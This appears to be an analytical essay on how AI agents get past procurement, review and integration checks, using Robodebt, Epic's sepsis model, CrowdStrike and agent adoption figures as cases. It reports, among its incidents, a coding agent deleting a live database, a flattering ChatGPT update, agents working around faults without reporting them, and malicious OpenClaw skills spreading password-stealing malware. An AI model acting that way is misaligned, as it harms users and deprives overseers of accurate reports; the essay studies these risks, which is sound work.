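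After a test release of about 1,000 cases, the department started sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. It was now contacting as many people in a week as it had previously investigated in a year. Glenn reports that it planned about 783,000 cases for 2016–17. The department had not properly evaluated its 2015 pilot, in which only about 40% of people made contact. From that figure alone, it should have suspected that the software would average most people's earnings. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

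Glenn describes Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers while studying. The system gave her a debt of A$4,386, and a collection agency demanded immediate payment. After the department reassessed her case by hand, the debt fell to A$508.

But manual processing alone did not protect people. In the year before the online system was ready, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 mismatches, five times the old annual number. The old procedure had protected people because officers had to find out when each person was paid, and because the time this took limited how many cases they could handle.

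### Reviewers found the legal error in 2014

An ordinary review caught the fault in Robodebt before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs what happened to the warning.

Human Services had to develop the scheme with Social Services, the department responsible for benefits policy. Social Services officials heard about the idea at meetings in October 2014. One thought it laughable and another wanted to swear, but neither told Human Services. On 31 October one of them asked colleagues for advice. David Mason, a policy adviser, replied within a week that averaging was not consistent with the legislation, that the debts could be wrong, and that he could not see how the government would defend them in court.

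The lawyers did not reply until 18 December, when they wrote in a single sentence that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. By then the Christmas shutdown had apparently begun, and nobody passed the conclusion on before the holiday. In this case, the reviewers' slowness delayed the warning without slowing the scheme. Human Services had already circulated a draft proposal on 12 December. A checklist on its last page was marked "yes" for whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" for whether the scheme needed legislation. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's own lawyers.

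The warning reached ministers in February 2015, in a briefing that said the law would have to change. By 3 March the proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated no legislation was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal.

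Later reviewers had several more chances to stop the scheme. By December 2016, about three months after the full launch, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. Glenn investigated, and in his April 2017 report he criticised the testing, the staff training and the speed of the rollout, and recommended that any expansion be gradual. But he also said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and he did not question whether averaging was legal. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled Glenn's office. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

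Complaints were a poor guide to the scale of the problem. Human Services counted complaints from fewer than 1% of the people who received letters. Glenn thought this might be because staff reassessed many disputed debts without recording a complaint. Members of an appeals tribunal also cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected each case but kept using averaging. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and nobody asked the firm to finish it.

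Two court cases forced the government to ask its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who confirmed the error in September 2019. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone on 19 November 2019, five years after Mason's advice and more than three years after the full launch. In the simple model, the latency was a few months and the response time was nearly three years.

The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Royal Commission, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) gives slightly higher figures of at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, against about 433,000 people. The judge approved A$475 million in new compensation,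 on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the simpler payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. These sums don't cover the worst of the harm, as the judge wrote that there were many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt.

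### Epic's sepsis model: a tool inside software that hospitals already had

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis came as part of the electronic health record that many American hospitals already used. A hospital could therefore skip much of the usual rollout, including finding a new supplier and connecting its product to patient data. AI agents may be able to skip even more of it. The hospital still had to choose the score at which the tool would alert staff, but it did not have to check first whether high scores went to the right patients.

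Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which used past records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), and sepsis developed in 7% of them.

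The main result was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This means that 63% of the time, a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't, compared with 50% by chance. MedCity News (2021) described the result as classifying 63% of patients correctly, but that is a different measure, which depends on where the hospital sets the alert threshold.

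In the same study, the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, so only about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis. Andrew Wong, who led the study, told MedCity News that the tool added little to what doctors were already noticing.

Epic disputed the findings, partly over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The tool's performance also varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47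 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good). Other hospitals therefore could not tell from Michigan's result how well the tool would work for them.

A legal or security review would almost certainly have missed this fault, because the tool broke no rule and leaked no data. A trial on the hospital's own patients would probably have caught it. Michigan's figures work out to about 250 stays with sepsis a month, so a hospital of that size could have run the tool silently for a month and seen that it missed most of them. A small hospital would have needed longer, or could have tested the tool on old records, as the Michigan researchers did.

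The tool has improved since then. Epic released a second version in November 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic's software trains it on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had switched to it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's own figures, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems.

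False alarms remain common. When each health system set the tool to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get poor results even with the better version. The study did not measure whether the tool saved lives.

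### CrowdStrike: one file for everybody

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million computers crashed and could not restart properly. They made up less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, affecting some 1.3 million passengers.

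Many customers had guarded against this kind of accident by keeping CrowdStrike's main program one or two versions behind the latest, so that other customers would meet any new faults first. But the July update was a small configuration file that described suspicious behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike sent such files to everyone immediately, whatever version of the program they had chosen. Even customers who staggered their rollout of the program could therefore receive the file in the same hour as everyone else.

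According to CrowdStrike, the file used 21 pieces of information where the program supplied only 20. An automatic check should have rejected it, but the check also had a bug. CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were off or disconnected throughout that period escaped. The file went out in the middle of a working afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, where office workers who had shut down their machines for the night had an unplanned safety buffer.

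Withdrawing the file took 78 minutes, which was very quick compared with Robodebt but much too slow for a file that could reach millions of computers in that time. Withdrawing it also did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often by hand, and Delta did not return to normal until 25 July.

Customers could not have caught this fault in their ordinary reviews, because they had approved the product long before and did not see the file before it arrived. CrowdStrike would probably have caught it by trying the file on a single Windows computer. Even without a test, sending the file in stages would have limited its reach. If the first stage had gone to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million computers that crashed and had lasted longer than 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed.

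CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to progressively larger ones, and customers can choose to receive them early or late. The files exist to catch new kinds of attack, so computers in the last group wait longer for that protection. As with thalidomide, those who wait benefit only if others go first. The same is true of waiting periods for new software packages.

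### The objection that inertia is blind

Inertia delays good products as well as bad ones, so it protects patients only if what the hospital already has is safe. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis tool in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the first. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after the second version came out. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' comparison, a patient flagged by the second version was roughly twice as likely to have sepsis as one flagged by the first.

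Reviewers can miss problems too. Someone with a form to complete and a deadline to meet may tick a box without considering the question behind it, as apparently happened with the Robodebt checklist. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that such checklists make clear which legal risk the advice concerns and who gave the advice. It also recommended that any legal advice on the need for new legislation go to cabinet ministers with the proposal. These changes would make it easier to spot a box ticked without thought, but they would help less against a sponsor willing to deceive the reviewers, as Withnell was.

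But a limit that takes no account of quality has one advantage over a review, because it works even if nobody's judgment is right. If Human Services had adopted averaging in July 2015 but had still been able to process only 20,000 cases a year, fewer than 90,000 people would have received an unlawful debt by November 2019, even if every case had led to one. That is about a fifth of the actual number, and the limit would have held whether or not officials lied to the Ombudsman.

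It also had a cost, since the department left some 280,000 mismatches a year unexamined, and some of those people had been overpaid. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 cases had probably already yielded most of the money, because officers had chosen them carefully. None of its 57 recommendations would restore a cap on the number of notices. They rely on better advice, consultation, auditing and appeals, so they depend on someone noticing the next error and someone else listening.

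Staggered adoption protects later adopters only if someone notices the early failures. When a computer crashes, its owner knows at once, so a staged release of the CrowdStrike file would have worked even if nobody had been looking for problems. But a case of sepsis that Epic's model missed looks like any other case that doctors were slow to recognise. Hospitals took up the model's first version over several years, so the early ones could have warned the rest, but Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that waited until 2020 might have learned little from one that started in 2018.

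Much of the delay in an ordinary rollout is therefore less useful than a short trial such as the English hospitals' shadow mode. A hospital in a hurry could cut the waiting and keep the trial, but it would then be among the first to use the product and would have fewer mistakes by other hospitals to learn from.

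## How AI agents get past procurement and integration

The housing association that wanted an AI tool to rank its repair requests faced months of forms, reviews and technical work. One of its clerks could give the day's requests to a personal AI agent this evening. The agent might put reports of a gas smell near the bottom of the list, as the official tool did. But no lawyer, security officer or technician would have checked the agent first, and there would be no pilot to give staff a chance to notice the mistake.

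Personal accounts are one of several routes past the usual steps, and each route takes different people out of the process.

| Route | Step it removes | Who no longer looks | Who may still look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use personal accounts | Purchase request, security and legal review | Managers, security staff and lawyers | The employee |
| A supplier adds an agent to software the organisation already has | The search for a supplier, and often the review | Buyers and reviewers, who approved an older version | Whoever controls the software's settings |
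| The agent works through the screen and keyboard | Connection to data | Technicians | Whoever decides what the user's account can open |
| The agent writes the connection itself | The technicians' part of the work | Technicians, unless somebody asks them to check the code | The employee who wanted the connection |
| The agent buys a service | Purchase request | The budget holder and the purchasing department | The person who approves the payment |
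| A government buys centrally for its agencies | Each agency's own competition and contract talks | Local buyers and the specialists who would have scored the bids | The central buyer and the agency's security staff |

### Agents that need no purchase request

Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced a rival called Dots three weeks later. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that these agents can access a user's email, logins and calendar. Dots at first required a subscription of $100 to $200 a month, according to *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Verge. Fortune reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers. An employee can afford that without asking anyone, so there is no purchase request to alert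 a manager.

Employers can often stop outside apps from connecting to their mail systems. Personal agents therefore get furthest in organisations that haven't set this limit, including those too small to employ anyone who would. Meta started offering Muse to small businesses only weeks after the consumer launch, as Hale (2026) describes in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*. In a shop with three staff, the owner handles purchasing and legal questions and also uses the product, so there isn't much of a procurement process to skip.

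Larger organisations may get an agent from a supplier they approved long ago. Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals this way, as part of their records software. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, the commentator Daniel Miessler describes Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that he thinks people can treat like a knowledge worker. He had expected a start-up to sell something like this, but it came as a sub-product of Anthropic's existing platform. He expects OpenAI to follow soon and thinks Microsoft could do the same.

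A customer who already pays Anthropic has no new supplier to vet, but the old approval may cover little of what the new feature does. A security officer who reviewed a word processor in 2019 would have asked where it stored documents, but would have had no reason to ask whether it could email them to people unprompted. Because the approval is still on file, the organisation may believe somebody has checked the agent.

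### Agents that make their own connections

According to InternetUA, Muse and Dots combine a language model with software that lets it operate a computer and a browser. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each Dot gets its own computer in the cloud. Such an agent can work with almost any program a person can open, so nobody has to build an integration between them.

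In the English chest-scan programme, connecting the tool to each hospital's systems was also a chance to test it. A technician who builds such a connection has to decide which records the tool may read. But an agent that signs in as an employee can usually read everything the employee can, including files unrelated to the task.

An organisation may object to an agent using its site. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026), a summary of an industry newsletter, says that Amazon quickly blocked Muse from its site and cited data security. Amazon may also have commercial reasons, since a shopping agent comes between a shop and its customers. The block put friction back for everyone who wanted to use Muse there, much faster than millions of users could have adjusted their settings.

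When two systems do need a software connection, an agent can write it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what the company's own staff in business functions did with Codex, an agent that began as a coding tool. Someone in finance who once had to ask an engineer to link two systems can now get a working link from an agent the same afternoon.

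Waiting for the engineer had little value in itself, but the engineer might have known that "date" means the invoice date in one system and the payment date in the other. The person in finance may know this too, and would then judge the result better than any engineer. The danger is greatest when neither the agent nor its user knows, because code that confuses the two dates will run without an error message.

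People can also share procedures they have written themselves. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", a feature for sharing instructions for complex work. Without any formal rollout, a useful skill can spread through an office in a day, along with any mistake in it.

### Agents that buy, and governments that buy faster

Muse can handle payments through Stripe Link, an online payment service, according to ClawBeat. Before a consequential action, it shows the user an approval card outside the chat, where text planted by an attacker should be less able to interfere. A person still has to approve the purchase, but it is usually the person who wanted it. A purchase request, by contrast, goes to somebody else, who may know that the organisation already owns something similar or had trouble with the same supplier last year.

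Governments have shortened purchasing without using agents. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, arranged for each agency to get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. At that price, a budget holder has little reason to ask whether the product is worth the money. The central deal also spares each agency the contract talks that delayed the English hospitals.

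A central buyer can afford better lawyers and security experts than a small agency, so a single review may be more thorough than the many it replaces. But the review is less likely to show how a product performs on a particular agency's cases. If all the agencies start in the same month, none of them can learn from another's bad experience.

### Inside the AI companies

AI companies face the least outside friction when they deploy agents in their own offices. Staff need no supplier, contract or licence for a tool their employer makes, and the people who can repair it work in the same building. OpenAI says its workers have "broad, low-friction access" to agents.

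OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. The company measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. Through August 2025, Codex produced less than 10% of the average employee's tokens, and ChatGPT was still the usual tool. The average engineer had moved mostly to Codex by December, and staff in legal, finance and recruiting followed around April 2026. By June, Codex produced more than 85% of the average employee's output tokens. Token counts probably exaggerate the change, because an agent that works alone for an hour produces much more text than a short chat.

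Even with almost no procurement, then, the switch took about a year. People may have needed time to change their habits, but the tool's limits may have held them back more, since Codex became much more capable during that year and the lawyers and recruiters switched faster than the engineers had. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption outside OpenAI was "lower and more uneven", although the number of active users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Friction explains some of the difference, and so does the fact that OpenAI employees tend to be keen on AI.

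Research has changed the most. As recently as 2025, people at Anthropic were copying short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

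OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), comes closer to measuring achievement. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

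Success also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Someone who delegates ten two-to-four-hour tasks can expect four or five to succeed unaided, but still has to find out which ones did.

At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Both figures can be true because AI can write most of the lines in a change that a person still steers or contributes to.

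DeepMind also said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of its Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He has also said that agents now control part of the lab's computing power and choose which experiments to run with it. The lab has not disclosed how much they control, and Kavukcuoglu says full recursive self-improvement is still far away, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The October statement rested on an internal index of capability, which is better evidence than one leader's impression, but the statement may already be out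 of date.

People at these companies still make the most consequential decisions. OpenAI's September report says people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

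But some smaller checks are disappearing. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance has fallen because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding sessions. OpenAI reports this as the removal of a bottleneck, which it surely is for the researchers. However, an engineer who heard the same complaint from five people in a week could suspect a shared fault, while five agents that each work around it for one researcher may not report it to anyone. OpenAI does not report that a fault went unnoticed in this way, but it would be hard to know, since nobody held office hours to find shared faults.

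### Would a drop-in AI worker spread suddenly?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument that friction could disappear suddenly. He observed that the chatbots of 2024 took a lot of work to use well. They could hold only short exchanges and knew nothing about the company they were helping, so firms had to build software and change procedures around them. He expected developers to remove these limits within a few years and produce a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could introduce to its files, colleagues and software as it would a new employee.

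Such a worker would need little integration, because offices already have everything a remote employee needs. Aschenbrenner also thought it might arrive before most firms had finished integrating the weaker models. Those firms would then go from using AI very little to using it for whole jobs, and the economic effect could come suddenly.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue the opposing case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that a company can release a product to everybody overnight, but people adopt it only by using it, and they need time to change how they work and learn what can go wrong. Agents also have a reliability problem. Mistakes in booking travel matter much less than mistakes in driving a car, but they are still serious enough that a developer can't let an agent learn from them on real customers.

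Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. An agent can read every document in the housing association and still not know that one tenant never reports anything until it is an emergency. Developers may have to learn such things separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation, because privacy rules limit how much they can carry from one to the next. The law slows deployment further where mistakes are serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to add new limits as new dangers appear. They cite the circuit breakers that stock exchanges introduced after automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in 2010.

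Aschenbrenner partly addresses this by comparing an agent to a new employee. New employees don't know the tacit rules either, and they learn them by asking questions and being corrected. If an agent can learn the same way, the need for tacit knowledge delays its deployment by weeks rather than decades. But employers tolerate a newcomer's mistakes because one person can make only so many in a week. An agent that handles a thousand cases a week has to be far more reliable before its employer can tolerate its mistakes too.

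The two sides also disagree about which earlier technology to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether people have adopted generative AI faster than personal computers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons and took off within years. It also objects that a survey of adults leaves out businesses that build AI into their own systems, and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

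The reply does, however, grant that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, and that their forecast for the 2035 labour market is probably closer to right than wrong. It objects that slow institutions are evidence about institutions and do not make AI a normal technology. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan repeat that firms must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before AI has much economic effect. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but agrees that the economy still looks as it would if AI were an ordinary new technology. Miessler, by contrast, is 85% sure that the drop-in worker already exists.

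Much of this argument is about when AI will change the economy, but a safety buffer can disappear well before then. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, electricity, the wiring could shock workers during the decades before factories gained much from electric power. Similarly, an agent that adds nothing to a firm's productivity can still send a thousand wrong letters. Figures on output and jobs are therefore a poor measure of exposure, the number of people a faulty agent could reach.

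### Accounts and weekly users

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, CNA reported. ClawBeat reported that Muse had an estimated 642,000 daily users on American phones after 12 days, about three times as many as ChatGPT's mobile app at the same stage. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch showing that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way.

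These figures show that millions of people took up an agent within weeks, without any employer approving it. Few products that pass through a purchasing department could spread that quickly. The figures come from different dates, so they don't show what share of the accounts people regularly use.

User counts don't measure how much people let Muse do. Somebody who asks it for a restaurant once a week counts the same as somebody who lets it answer their customers. Data from the approval cards would be a better measure. Meta presumably knows how many consequential actions users approve each week, how many they refuse, and how long they look at a card before deciding. The same data for Dots would be useful now that a subscription costs $20, particularly for the versions OpenAI designed for marketing, legal work and accounting.

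Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. They put adoption above 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This is a kind of staggered adoption between countries.

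### What firms report

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok, 2026, in *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%, so the two series can't be joined.

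Under the broader question, the share of American employers using AI rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If that rise of about 0.7 percentage points a month continued, half would be using AI in about three years.

The Bureau then changed the question again. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order now requires it to ask about "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI. The overall figure hardly moved, from 24.2% to 25.0%.

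Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of those with one to four. At first sight, this counts against the idea that procurement holds AI back, since the biggest firms have the most procurement.

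A large firm counts as a user if any of its people use AI for any business purpose. If a firm of 250 were made up of about sixty four-person groups, each deciding independently and with a 23% chance of using AI, at least one group would almost certainly use it. The actual share of large firms counted as users is 41%. Some of the gap arises because groups within a firm don't decide independently. For the rest, either big firms' rules are still keeping AI out, or the person who fills in the form doesn't know what colleagues are doing.

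Surveys of firms are likely to miss unapproved use of AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed workers instead for their 2024 *Work Trend Index* and found that 78% of those who used AI at work had brought their own tools. Some employers allowed this, so the figure is an upper limit on unapproved use among the people surveyed. It is also more than two years old and mostly concerns chatbots. Pasting text into a chatbot can leak information and produce bad advice, but a person still has to act on the answer, whereas an agent with access to a work account can act by itself.

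Other surveys suggest that use is broad and shallow. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. The Census figure for roughly the same period was far lower, at 18%, probably in part because the Census counts all firms equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure to 32%, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a summary of a Census paper.

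The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed how many people they employed.

So far, these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than Aschenbrenner's. But they all count the hours a person spends using AI, which made sense for chatbots. An agent may take five minutes of somebody's time and then work for six hours. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents together ran for 5.7 working days per day in October, and a survey of the researcher's own hours would miss nearly all of that. If use elsewhere moves from chatbots to agents, such surveys will increasingly understate it.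 The executives also answered before Muse or Dots existed.

### Medicine, law and other licensed work

American health care businesses use AI slightly more than other businesses do, even though medicine should be a hard case for fast adoption. In the last survey before the Census Bureau's latest rewording, 27.6% of firms in health care and social assistance had used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. Kent Applied also reports that nursing homes and other residential facilities used it about half as often as doctors' offices and other outpatient services, and that the sector's lead is shrinking.

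In the survey, a clinic counts as a user if AI writes its appointment letters. Software that reads scans is a medical device and needs a regulator's approval, but software that writes letters usually doesn't. The English chest-scan tools, which were devices, had not reached every hospital trust in the programme after almost two years. The survey and the English programme are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that licensing slows the use of AI for diagnosis but not for much of the related paperwork.

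Mistakes in paperwork can harm patients too. If an agent sorting a surgery's incoming messages files one about chest pain with the requests for repeat prescriptions, the patient's care is delayed just as it would be if a device had misread a scan. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the strictest limits apply to the most serious tasks, but those limits depend on how products are classified, and a general-purpose agent can gradually move from harmless tasks to serious ones without anyone submitting a new product for approval.

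Lawyers need a licence to practise, but the software they draft with doesn't need one. Lawyers at OpenAI were therefore able to move to Codex about as freely as its recruiters did, and by June 2026 the median employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025. These figures don't show how much of the text went into contracts or court filings. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that work such as preparing filings is the hardest to evaluate because it has no single right answer. The safeguard is a qualified person who reads the draft and takes responsibility for it, and it weakens if the number of drafts grows faster than the time available to read them.

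### Approval by one person

Of the steps in deploying AI, agents make the purchase request and the technical connection easiest to skip. Individuals, very small firms and AI companies can already do without both. There is less evidence that people in larger organisations skip reviews, partly because those who do don't report it. Licences for medical devices are still required, and employers and sites such as Amazon still limit outside software.

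In most of the checks that remain in agents' daily work, one person approves one action shortly before it takes effect. For example, a Muse user taps an approval card, a Google engineer accepts a code change, or a lawyer signs a draft. This approval can catch an obvious mistake, but it can't reveal a pattern across many cases, as a pilot program can, and it doesn't warn later users about problems earlier users had.

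Checking agents' work also depends on having enough time. An OpenAI researcher's agents run for 5.7 working days each day, so a researcher who did nothing but check their work would have about ten minutes for each hour the agents worked.

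## What went wrong when AI skipped the steps

Skipping a step does harm only if the step would have caught something. To judge that, one needs to know which step was missing, how many people or systems the fault reached, how long it went unnoticed, and what the people who do that step normally look for. The table applies these questions to seven failures, including two that involve OpenClaw, a free AI agent, and two that involve ChatGPT.

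| Failure | Missing step | Exposure | Time until someone noticed | Would the step have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, 2026 | Set-up by a technician, security review | At least 63,000 installations by late March | Days | Very probably |
| Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, 2026 | Review before publication | 824 add-ons by mid-February, victims unknown | About a week | Probably, for most of them |
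| Wrong advice from an AI tool at Amazon, 2026 | A check by somebody who knew the system | Part or all of one very large shop | Probably minutes | Possibly |
| Database deleted by Replit's coding agent, 2025 | Separation of test data from live data | One company | Within a day | Almost certainly |
| Recalled AI medical devices | Clinical testing | 60 of 950 devices, patients unknown | Under a year for 43% of recalls | Often |
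| Flattering update to ChatGPT, April 2025 | A test for flattery | About 500 million weekly users | Two or three days | Yes, if OpenAI had acted on the result |
| Harm to vulnerable ChatGPT users | Following users for months | Hundreds of millions of weekly users | About a year | Only a long study |

### OpenClaw on the open internet

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. According to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), it runs on the user's own computer, connects to a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, and can answer emails, manage calendars and book hotels. It is free, so nobody needed approval from a purchasing department to get it.

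OpenClaw became popular very suddenly, in the last week of January 2026. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed computers, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of visible installations rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. The scan included only installations whose control page anyone on the internet could reach, and missed those that accepted connections only from their own computer, so the total number of users was larger.

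Most installations still required a token, which works like a password, so reaching the page was not enough to take control. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that many exposed installations had three serious software flaws for which attack code was publicly available. Fixes were available too, though only a minority of the exposed systems were running the latest version.

Later counts disagree widely. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported more than 135,000 for 12 February. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, reports about 500,000, of which more than 15,000 were open to direct attack. A post on longform.social puts the number of live installations at 63,070 on 31 March. The scans may have used different definitions, and some may have counted copies that people had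 already switched off. Even the lower March figure is almost three times the number Censys had warned about two months earlier.

The sources also disagree about the cause. Censys says that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the same computer, while SiliconANGLE says it accepts them from anywhere unless the user restricts it. *ASTELD* attributes the problem to faulty configuration, cloud set-ups and users' choices. Whichever is right, the missing step was the part of integration in which a technician decides what a program can reach and who can reach the program. IT departments routinely check which services are open to the internet and would very probably have found the problem, but most people who install an agent at home don't have an IT department.

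### Add-ons that nobody had vetted

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", which are mostly written instructions for doing something new. They can find these skills on ClawHub, a public registry. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and another site between 27 January and 1 February, the week OpenClaw surged in popularity.

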